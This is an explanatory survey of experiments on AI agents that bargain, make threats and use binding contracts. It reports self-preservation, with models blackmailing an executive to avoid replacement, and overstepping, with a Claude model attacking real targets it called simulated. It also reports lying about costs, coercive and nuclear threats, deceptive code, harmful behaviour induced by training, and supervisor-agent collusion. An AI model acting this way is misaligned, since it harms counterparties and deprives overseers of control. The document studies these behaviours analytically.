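Revealing the other side's limit might help people if they lose because they cannot see it, but an agent that knows exactly how much a buyer can pay can also demand nearly all of it. *Who Should Know What?* tested both possibilities in November 2026 with ten models: GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7.

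In the main experiments, each model bargained against copies of itself at three levels of information. At the lowest level, each agent received only its own values. At the coarse level, it also received a rough hint about the other agents' values, such as which goods they preferred. At the full level, it received their exact values. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own gain, so the results show how the models bargain for a selfish principal, not what they would judge fair.

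In the simplest game, a buyer and a seller took turns proposing a price for one item. If one side gets a share s of the gains, the researchers scored the deal as

4s(1 − s),

which is Nash's product of gains, rescaled so that an even split scores 1. A 70–30 split scores 0.84, and a failed negotiation scores 0.

With four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's deal rate from 70% to 93%, but one side usually got almost everything in those deals. The average score of its completed deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24, about what a 94–6 split would score.

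Each agent's share of the gains depended on who spoke first. With only two messages, the game is the Ultimatum Game described earlier. Under full information, GPT-5.1 sellers kept 97.3% of the gains when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it. With coarse information, they kept 68.8% and 27.4% respectively, perhaps because an agent that has to guess the other's limit leaves some margin for error.

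Longer negotiations made the split more even for several models. With full information, the average score of Claude Opus 5.5's deals rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. Grok 4.7 changed much less, and its sellers still took 98.7% when they started a six-message negotiation. The side that spoke first also made the last offer, so in theory it could always hold out for nearly everything. GPT-5.1 sometimes did this. Under full information, 17 of its 30 six-message negotiations went to the last possible offer, and in 13 of those the model demanded more than it had before.

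Informing only one side did not always help that side, as in the Edinburgh experiments, where less informed agents often did better. In two-message negotiations where only the seller was told the other side's limit, sellers gained if they made the offer. If the buyer made the offer, sellers running on nine of the ten models did no better, or did worse, than when both sides had coarse information.

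Secrecy has drawbacks too, because it leaves room for false claims. In one negotiation where each agent knew only its own limit, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 falsely told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below the seller's cost. The buyer raised its offer to 26, just under its limit of 26.6. The seller refused, and both lost a deal that would have benefited them.

### When a bigger share means a smaller total

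The price of a single item affects only who gets the gains, but in a trade of several goods, pressing for a better deal can also reduce the total. Take one set of values from *Who Should Know What?*. Agent A has two units of X and one of Y, and agent B has one unit of X and two of Y. A values X at 40 and Y at 60, while B values X at 90 and Y at 10. They could make either of these trades:

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
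|---|---|---|---|
| A gives two X for two Y | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| A gives one X for two Y | 80 | 70 | 150 |

A gains more from the second trade, although the total gain is lower. If A knows B's exact values, it can work out that B would still gain and might accept. The researchers call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers both the other side's gain and the total. In this example, the extractive trade also makes the gains more equal, so an egalitarian would prefer it.

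The table below shows how much of the highest possible total four of the models achieved when trading two goods:

| Model | Knew only which good the other preferred | Knew exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

The two models that had been finding nearly the best trades did worse when given the exact values. In markets that gave B more opportunity to extract, GPT-6 Sol's extractive counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The two models that had been missing good trades used the exact values to find better ones. With ten types of goods, where good trades are harder to find, exact values raised the total for nine of the ten models.

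Full information was most harmful in auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. The rules matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded only if the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price. At the coarse level, the agents knew how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, but not the amounts.

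| Model | Share of possible gains, coarse information | Share of possible gains, full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The rules paired the right buyers and sellers, so each model would have achieved more than 99% of the possible gains if every pair that could profit had traded. But under full information, sellers asked for more, and buyers offered less with every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If both know this and each tries to take three quarters of the gain, the buyer bids 50, the seller asks for 70, and they don't trade. Two agents who each demand 60 out of 100 fail to agree for the same reason.

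The total fell for nine of the ten models, with Gemini 3.7 Flash again the exception. It also fell in all six pairings of different models tested. The agents had one chance to name a price and ran at low reasoning effort, so the losses might be smaller if the agents could revise their bids or think for longer.

### One agent each, or one for everyone?

Exact values may be more useful to a neutral mediator than to rivals. In another test with four of the models, a third copy of the model acted as mediator. It knew both sides' values and proposed a trade to maximize their total gain, and both agents had to accept it. The resulting gain was close to the maximum. When the mediator had less information, it did worse than agents that negotiated directly, because those agents could learn about each other by talking.

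A single agent that serves everyone can also avoid some of the losses that separate agents cause. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks that involve sharing, such as dividing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted.

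So agents that haggle efficiently over a used bike may still waste value when several people share something. Simple rules sometimes helped. Naming a team leader and clearly stating priorities improved results for shared budgets, and making agents read their messages before ordering prevented some of the failed food orders. But a single agent or mediator must weigh its users' interests against each other, so someone has to choose its welfare function. A function that maximises the total benefit would choose the first trade between A and B above, which gives B four times as much as A.

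### Higher stakes, longer relationships and coercion

Large companies such as Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate. A supplier that loses 13% on a major contract loses far more money than an employee who gets $2.68 less for a used item. People may supervise agents more closely when the stakes are high, but opponents also have more reason to look for weaknesses. Anthropic notes that its used-goods market was not especially competitive or adversarial. The participants were volunteers who worked together, and one asked his agent not to haggle because he wanted his coworkers to think he was nice.

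Most of these experiments also consist of separate deals, so an agent cannot build a reputation or punish a partner later. *E-Commerce Bench* is an exception, because the models could return to the same suppliers. Sixteen of the 18 models paid more than expected from their earlier prices when they bought an item again from the same honest supplier. They did not seem to get better terms through repeat business, though the suppliers were simulated and real ones might reward loyalty.

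The experiments provide the least evidence about coercion. In the buying, selling and trading games, an agent that walks away keeps what it started with. Agents can bluff or make greedy demands, but they cannot make the other side worse off for refusing an offer, which is how threats change a deal. A model that bargains well in these games might still give in to threats of real harm, or make them itself.

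## Do language models threaten, and do their threats work?

Language models do make threats, even of nuclear attack, when researchers put them in a setting that invites it. It is harder to establish whether they would carry out their threats and whether the other side gives in because of them. Neither can be inferred from how often a model makes threats.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. The study appeared in February and used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once.

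On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one. They moved at the same time and saw each other's announcements and actions only afterwards. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each action had a score that the models could not see, such as 40 for large military exercises, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the higher-scoring action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

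In every game at least one side signalled that it might use nuclear weapons, and in 95% of games at least one side used them on the battlefield. Payne counted 285 conditional threats, statements of the form "if you do this, we will do that". GPT-5.2 made 241 of them, Claude 34 and Gemini 10. GPT-5.2's games lasted longer, but it still made nearly five times as many threats per turn as Claude.

However, the rules called for such statements by requiring each model to give a "conditional signal" about its resolve on every turn. The counts therefore show how each model responded when asked for a warning, but give little evidence of how often it would threaten unasked.

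### Did the models do what they announced?

To check whether the models did what they announced, Payne subtracted the score of the announced action from the score of the action they chose. A gap of less than about 50 points counted as a match.

| Model | Did what it announced | Went further | Did less |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
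| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude did what they had announced about equally often, but when they didn't, GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it had announced and Claude tended to do more. At low levels of conflict, 84% of Claude's actions matched its announcements. Between 200 and 500 points, a range that includes the first use of nuclear weapons, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced.

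With the 50-point allowance, some broken promises count as kept. Military exercises score 40 and a full-scale conventional assault scores 80, so a model that announced exercises and then launched an assault would count as having kept its word.

These figures cover every announced action, so they also don't measure how often the models carried out their conditional threats. To measure that, one would have to find the threats that an opponent defied and check what the threatener did next. Some threats were too vague to check. In one game, GPT-5.2 promised to answer further advances or nuclear use "with appropriate measures", which almost any response would satisfy.

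Payne argues that GPT-5.2 usually failed to back up its threats and that its opponents learned to discount them. But those opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve highly credible 51% of the time, compared with 46% for Claude and 26% for Gemini. Payne attributes this to their trust that GPT-5.2 would show restraint, a kind of credibility that encourages aggression.

Believing an opponent's reputation for bluffing can also be dangerous. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat and then made only a conventional attack. On the next turn, Gemini cited its opponent's habit of saying one thing and doing another, and predicted another conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes instead. The simulation included random accidents that could escalate an action, and one of these turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war.

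### Did the threats work?

The opponent chose a less aggressive action on the next turn after 77 of the 285 conditional threats (27%). The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude were almost the same, at 27% and 29%, even though the two models differed in how closely their actions matched their statements.

These numbers do not show that the threats caused the retreats, because Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated after turns without a threat. If that rate was 25%, the threats made almost no difference, and if it was 40%, they may have made matters worse.

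An opponent could retreat after a threat for several other reasons. It saw the threatener's actions as well as its words, and could have been responding to those actions. An opponent already near the top of the scale had little room to move up. And if an accident had pushed a model's action up the scale, returning to its original plan could look like backing down.

The 27% figure could also understate how often threats work. Many threats aim to stop an opponent from escalating, as when a country warns that it will retaliate against a nuclear strike. If the opponent then carries on as before without using nuclear weapons, the warning may have worked, but the study counts it as a failure.

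Unlike history, a simulation can be replayed, so researchers could use one to settle whether threats work. They could save a game at the moment of a threat and replay the next turn many times with and without it. Payne's 21 games do not include such a test.

### Coercion over a meeting time

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI assistants negotiate a meeting time for their users. They told the first assistant to negotiate fairly in the comparison runs, and in other runs to get its preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, they also gave it tools that could penalize the other side, so that it could make credible threats.

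An assistant negotiating fairly got its preferred slot only 2.7% of the time. The other instructions changed this a great deal, but often at the price of having no meeting at all:

| Instruction | Got its preferred slot | No deal |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |

The researchers gave the first assistant 1 point for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and nothing for a costly slot or no deal. Assistants that used coercion averaged about 0.54, barely more than the 0.5 they could have earned by always settling for an acceptable slot. In almost half the runs, neither user got a meeting.

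The result depended heavily on the target. Most of the failures came when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise instead of conceding, while the coercing assistant held out for more. The coercion runs also stopped after eight messages, not twelve as in the other runs, so a few more might have ended in a deal with more messages.

Smith and colleagues can attribute the change to the instruction, but not to threats alone, because an assistant told to coerce may also argue harder and refuse more compromises. Some assistants rarely threatened. Across all the study's settings, Claude Opus 4.6 expressed a threat in only 17 of the 2,221 runs in which it was told to coerce. In tests where an agent needed another's approval, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 threatened in nearly every run, but the approving agent never gave a threat as its reason for agreeing.

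### How much did the rules and roles decide?

In Payne's nuclear game, the rules favoured escalation. The more aggressive side gained territory, so carrying out a threat could be the winning move, although fighting also wore down both sides' forces. Another rule weakened threats against an opponent's cities until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The finding that threats had to be backed by action is therefore partly a result of the scoring.

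The prompts also encouraged escalation. Models read in one scenario that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. No model chose any of the eight concession options in any game. Payne suggests that training may make capitulation harder to learn than escalation, but a model following its instructions would also have had little reason to concede.

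Some of the models' language came from their assigned roles. The profile for one country's leader described a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Gemini, playing that leader, repeated the phrase and described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool. This looks more like acting out the profile than like a strategy the model had discovered.

Yet the prompts cannot explain why models behaved differently in the same scenario. In the scenario about wavering allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went further than hinting that they were considering nuclear weapons. Claude and Gemini, given the same scenario, threatened cities within 16 turns.

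GPT-5.2's restraint was not stable either. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in every deadline game, but in only 17% of open-ended games. The deadline games also used different scenarios, some of which described a threat to national survival, so time pressure may not be the only cause of the difference.

### The Greenland simulations

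*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, May 2026) tested the effect of wording more directly, in a simulated dispute over American efforts to acquire Greenland. Models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds, choosing from eight actions each round. Four actions counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and moves to leave an alliance.

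The study reports 3,604 games with eight models: four American (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), three Chinese (Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.1) and one European (Mistral Large 3). In the English-language games, 10.7% of actions were escalatory when the prompt described the dispute neutrally. The rate rose to 28.6% when the prompt presented American acquisition of Greenland as a real possibility, and was 10.9% when it emphasised international law and Greenland's right to self-determination.

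All eight models scored higher on the study's escalation index under the coercive framing, but by very different amounts. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 0.061 to 0.077, and Kimi K2.6 from 0.065 to 0.248.

The headline number of games is misleading because many did not involve the models. Adl and Williams classify the 3,615 files in their archive, which include 11 reruns, by signs such as response time and cost. They label 2,185 as real model runs, 1,160 as output from a mock program that stood in for the models, and 270 as uncertain. All the real runs were in English, but about 15% of the games in the English sample behind the main results are still mock or uncertain.

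This undermines the study's claim that coercive framing halves the chance of the United States winning concessions peacefully. Only 58 games ended that way, and 49 of those were in Danish or Chinese, languages for which the study does not confirm any real model runs.

The effect of framing on escalation is large enough that the mock games probably don't explain it. Its meaning is less clear because the rates combine all six roles, so a rise could come from an American leader making more threats, from Denmark and Greenland resisting them, or from both. The comparison also doesn't show that legal language cancels out a coercive framing, because the 28.6% and 10.9% come from separate conditions and the second is close to the neutral rate. The study's mixed-framing condition would be the natural place to look for that effect.

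The Greenland games are therefore evidence of when models become more aggressive, but not of whether their threats succeed. To test whether threats succeed, the researchers would need to report how often targets conceded with and without pressure.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In the nuclear and Greenland games, the models had instructions to act as states in conflict. Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments drew attention because nobody told the models to threaten anyone. In the best-known scenario, a model managing email at a fictional company learns that an executive plans to replace it and finds evidence that the executive is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the plan.

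The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to protect itself or its assigned goal, and they placed the compromising secret where the model would find it. The results show that some models would resort to blackmail under these conditions, but a high rate in such a scenario is not an estimate of how often blackmail would happen in an ordinary office.

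Rates also vary widely between models. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a version of the test run in July on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, and on four retrained copies. All five blackmailed less than 3% of the time. Training on examples of harmful tool use had a much clearer effect on how often the model leaked confidential information in another part of the test, raising the rate from 4.6% to about 24%.

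Training a model to follow good rules does not reliably help either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow written principles that included avoiding harm and being honest. On the same family of tests, two of the three trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original, and the third about as often. These are small or older models, so current frontier models may behave differently.

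### From role-play to real power

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found Claude Opus 4 blackmailed significantly more often when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real. This does not fit neatly with the reassuring interpretation that models threaten only because they recognise a story and play their part, which would predict less blackmail in those cases. But the finding is only a correlation, and a model that reasons its way towards blackmail may also be more likely to take the story seriously.

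A model that believes a situation is fictional may still harm real people. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated. An agent with access to real accounts could likewise threaten a real person it believes is simulated.

Role-play is more useful for finding the conditions that produce threats than for predicting how common threats will be. The simulated crises suggest that these conditions include deadlines, warnings that weakness will be fatal, and goals that reward only winning. A company could easily put all three into an agent's instructions, for example by saying that the company will go bankrupt unless the agent wins a contract by Friday.

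Whether an agent's threats would succeed depends on things that most simulations leave out. A real victim can call the agent's owner, go to the police or stop replying. The agent also needs a way to do harm, such as control of a payment or a confidential file. Limiting that control would make its threats less credible, whatever it had learned to say.

### Copied, prompted or learned

A language model may make threats for at least three reasons. It may reproduce a pattern from human writing, follow the role its prompt gives it, or have learned during training that threats bring rewards. These reasons can overlap, since a role may call up a pattern from human writing that later training strengthens.

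*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) attributes blackmail to patterns in human texts, which often describe people using damaging information to bargain with someone more powerful. A model placed in that position continues the familiar story. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* proposes instead that models learn to comply as a way of managing threats to themselves, and switch to control when compliance fails. It notes that models blackmailed even when their replacement would have had the same goals, which is hard to explain if they cared only about achieving those goals. Both accounts interpret existing results, and no decisive experiment supports either.

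If a model makes threats because of the role its prompt gives it, a developer can change the prompt to prevent this. But a new prompt may not be enough if the model has learned from reward that threatening works.

There is little evidence of this last kind of threat in language models. The closest example is probably the price haggling in Hua and colleagues' study. Before training, their model opened one negotiation at its target of $209 and paid the full asking price of $275. After reinforcement learning, phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" appeared in 13.3% of its messages. But these are firm offers, not threats of harm. Liu and colleagues' buyer, also trained for profit, came to rely on persuasion.

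Neither experiment could have taught the agent to threaten harm, because neither gave it a way to hurt its partner. The small language model that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained on the game of Chicken came closer to making threats, since it learned to get its way in a game where a crash hurts both sides. But it only chose moves and did not announce conditions.

In the earlier example, a threatener demands 30 and would lose 10 by carrying out the threat. If each encounter stands alone, such training would probably favour bluffing, because an agent can collect 30 from anyone who gives in and avoid the loss of 10 by doing nothing to those who refuse. Training over long relationships could teach the more dangerous habit of carrying out threats, because a reputation for punishing refusals can make later demands more successful.

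Experiments with other kinds of misconduct give some reason to expect that models would learn to make threats if training rewarded it. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Versions that had first learned principles against causing harm reached 60% by then and roughly caught up after 120 steps. In 92% of these versions' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the principles did not apply.

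## Can binding agreements prevent bargaining failure?

In Payne's simulated crises, even the most consistent model departed from its announced action about a quarter of the time. A binding agreement prevents agents from breaking their word, or at least penalizes them for it. It can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma even for agents that meet only once, but it can enforce an unequal deal as firmly as a fair one.

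### How a conditional commitment changes the game

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3. Suppose Alice binds herself to cooperate whatever Bob does. Bob will still defect, because he gets 0 by defecting and only −1 by cooperating. But if she binds herself to cooperate if and only if Bob does, he gets −1 by cooperating and −2 by defecting, so he cooperates.

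If Bob also commits to "I will cooperate if you do", the two commitments do not determine what happens, because they are consistent with mutual cooperation and with mutual defection.

*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) avoided this circularity with a program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's before acting. Both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to a 1984 paper.

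The table shows what a player gets from three possible programs:

| Player's program | Against the copy-checker | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-checker | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Always cooperate | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| Always defect | −2 | 0 | −2 |

If Bob submits the copy-checker, Alice gets −1 by submitting an identical copy. Any other program makes Bob's program defect, which leaves her with −2 at best. The same is true for Bob, so neither can gain by switching. This makes the pair a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, so being able to read each other's code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

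The copy-checker is very fragile because it compares text rather than behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two firms that wrote the same rule independently would almost certainly use different variable names, so both would defect and get −2.

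### Programs that look at behaviour

Later programs cooperate with any partner that behaves well, however its code is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Two of these programs will cooperate with each other if the search allows long enough proofs, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

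*Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposes a simpler program. With a small probability ε it cooperates immediately, and otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, they run simulations within simulations until one cooperates immediately. Each program simulating another then copies that cooperation, so both original programs cooperate. Against this program, one that always defects gets 0 with probability ε and −2 otherwise. If ε is 0.05, that averages −1.9, which is worse than the −1 it would get by cooperating.

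With three players, each simulation has to simulate the two other players, so the number of simulations can grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) compares this to a hydra.

Language models can already read simple programs of this kind fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the programs' names hidden and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. In another test, Kimi K2 wrote its own programs. When told to use deception, it sometimes wrote code designed to mislead the other side, though this brought little advantage.

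Cooperation between programs isn't always desirable. Duclaux and colleagues found that programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. They regard this as a risk when one AI agent is supposed to supervise another, because the two could collude.

### Revealing secrets on condition

Agents that can read each other's programs may still have private information that matters, and this can cause conflict. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore studied agents that can choose what to reveal and how to act based on the other side's commitments.

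In one example, two countries dispute territory. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong and which of two sites is its weak point. Inspectors from country 1 could verify the army's strength, but they would also discover the weak point. Country 1 would gain 10 by attacking the right site and lose 20 by attacking the wrong one. Guessing would lose it 5 on average, so without an inspection it does not attack. After an inspection, it would know where to attack and gain 10. Country 2 may therefore keep the inspectors out even if its army is strong. Country 1 then assumes that the army is probably weak and makes an offer so low that a strong country 2 goes to war.

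A conditional commitment solves this problem. Country 2 can agree to admit the inspectors on the condition that country 1 binds itself not to exploit the weak point and to offer a split that reflects the army's true strength.

In the general model, each player chooses a commitment device with two parts. One part determines who sees the player's private information, and the other determines how the player acts. Both depend on the other players' devices. If everyone chooses the agreed devices, they share their information and carry out the agreed plan. If one player chooses a different device, the others share information only among themselves and punish that player.

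DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the players can achieve a set of payoffs in equilibrium if it meets two conditions, and that every equilibrium meets them:

- **Feasibility.** Some joint plan, which may involve chance, produces those payoffs.
- **Individual rationality.** Each player, knowing its own private information, expects at least as much as it could get if all the others punished it and kept their information from it.

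These conditions allow a buyer and a seller to reach the efficient deals that the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem rules out.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Players can prove that what they reveal is true, they can read each other's devices, and the devices are binding. Players also start with the same beliefs about what private information others might have, and they can all observe the same random signal. The result does not require a judge or mediator. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have this degree of transparency and commitment.

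They also wrote a program that achieves nearly the same result by simulation. It uses the shared random signal to make all the simulations stop together, which keeps them from multiplying forever. A player can gain slightly by deviating from it, by at most

u × [1/(1 − ε)² − 1],

where u is the highest payoff any player can get and ε is the probability of cooperating unconditionally. If ε is 0.01, this is about 2% of u.

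### Contracts that move rewards

Agents can also agree to change what they gain from each action, and then remain free to choose. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let one agent propose a contract for transferring rewards and gave every other agent a veto. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract under which a defector pays a cooperator 1.5 leads to these payoffs:

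| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Defect** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does, as it would be with any payment above 1. Both agents have a reason to sign, because without the contract they would both defect and get −2.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if only one agent can propose a contract, and it can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total reward. But the proposer takes the entire gain. In this game, the proposer can add a signing fee of 1, which gives it 0 and leaves the other agent with −2, the same as without a contract. The proof no longer works if two or more agents can make proposals. Developers could limit the size of payments to make the outcome fairer, though this might lower the total reward.

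The researchers also developed a training method called MOCA. The agents first practise under randomly chosen contracts and learn what each contract would be worth to them. The researchers then freeze this behaviour and train the agents to propose and accept contracts.

Groups of two, four and eight small agents played five games, including Cleanup and Harvest. In a traffic game, an ambulance could pay the cars ahead to let it through. The agents generally achieved a much higher total reward with contracts than without them. In the three more complex games, they usually did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise the total. The exception was Harvest with two agents, which had so much space that they rarely got in each other's way.

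The researchers set many of the contracts' terms themselves. In Cleanup, for instance, they decided that agents would pay each other for removing waste, and the agents negotiated only the price.

### Learning to propose and commit

Developers can't always arrange for agents to transfer rewards. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained small agents to commit to actions instead. Each round of their Markov Commitment Games has three stages:

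1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
3. If everyone commits, the game carries out the proposed actions. If anyone refuses, all the agents choose freely.

An agent learns a separate policy for each stage. Let m be the proposed actions and a the actions the agents would choose without a deal. If Qᵢ(s, m) and Qᵢ(s, a) are the total rewards that agent i can expect from these actions in situation s, its overall expected reward is

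Vᵢ(s) = E[c × Qᵢ(s, m) + (1 − c) × Qᵢ(s, a)],

where c is 1 if everyone commits and 0 otherwise, and E denotes an average.

The training method, differentiable commitment learning (DCL), adjusts all three policies to raise Vᵢ. A proposal changes the agent's reward partly by making the others more or less likely to commit. Unlike naive training, DCL calculates how the others respond to a proposal and uses this to improve the agent's proposals. The agents can see each other's policies during training or estimate them. An optional penalty discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be with no deal.

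In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DCL agents learned to propose mutual cooperation and commit to it almost every time. When there was no joint commitment, they defected. Agents trained separately with a standard method always ended up defecting. So did agents trained with MOCA, although Christoffersen and colleagues had found that MOCA solved this game. Zhu and colleagues attribute MOCA's failure to the lack of a hand-designed set of contracts, which suggests that MOCA depends heavily on choosing that set well.

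Zhu and colleagues also tested DCL in longer games. In one game, two agents start at opposite ends of a line. When one advances, it gains, but the other loses twice as much. DCL agents learned to stay back, while agents trained with the other methods did not.

Another game has 16 rounds. In each round, if one agent gives way, it loses 1 and the other gains 2, while both get 0 if they make the same choice. No plan for a single round benefits both agents, so the researchers let them commit to several rounds at once. The agents learned to take turns, so each gains 1 every two rounds.

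DCL with the penalty worked with up to ten agents in a game about contributing to a shared fund. The agents accepted the joint proposal more than 99% of the time.

The two sides had equivalent positions in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the line game and the turn-taking game, so these results provide little evidence of how DCL would divide the gains between unequal parties. The penalty does not favour equal deals, because it only compares each agent's result with what it would get without a deal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DCL agents also learned to accept plans in which they defected while their partner cooperated.

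### Contracts written by language models

Contracts can also help language models cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas. The models consistently defected when they played once without any help. Contracts for payments and a trusted mediator that could act for both sides worked best. Repeating the game worked much less well when the models' partners kept changing.

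*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., July 2026) studies models that negotiate their own terms in CT-Bench, a two-player board game. The players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of that square's colour, and neither player starts with any chips of the other's main colour. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and a player who fails scores 0.

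In the main version of the game, players can promise to pay for each other's later moves. These promises are not binding, and without contracts the players broke 32% of them.

Players could also negotiate a binding contract before the first move. The researchers compared three kinds:

- **Squares, in code.** The players agree who will pay for which squares. A judge, the model Qwen-3-235B, turns the agreement into structured data, and both players must approve it. The game then transfers the chips automatically, and a player who cannot pay scores 0.
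- **Squares, in words.** The negotiation itself serves as the contract. At each move, the judge reads it again and decides whether the other player has to pay.
- **Points.** Each player can promise the other up to 20 points if it reaches the goal. The judge records the terms, and the game transfers the points at the end.

Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen-3-235B and Qwen-3-30B, all of which newer models have overtaken. Each played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. On 20 boards both players could reach the goal alone, on 20 neither could, and on the other 40, the asymmetric ones, only Red could. The table shows averages for the six models:

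| Contract | Share of the highest joint score | Both reached the goal | Both did better than alone (asymmetric boards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Squares, in code | 89% | 79% | 6% |
| Squares, in words | 75% | 57% | 9% |
| Points | 78% | 62% | 10% |

Only the contracts written in code made a large difference to the joint score. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 46% of the time with contracts written in words, compared with 61% without a contract.

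The judge made only three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved, so its errors don't explain the problem. The contracts in words also covered about as many squares as those in code, roughly 1.3 per player. But each player needed help with two squares on these boards, so the models still had to make further deals. With contracts in words, they treated the incomplete agreement as if it were enough. They proposed only half as many further deals as with contracts in code, and they cited the contract in 94% of their refusals to trade, compared with 74% for contracts in code.

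### Why unequal positions remained hard

On an asymmetric board, Red can finish alone in six moves with 10 of its 16 chips left, which is worth 70 points. Blue gets nothing alone. If both finish by the shortest route, they score 140 together, so cooperation creates another 70 points.

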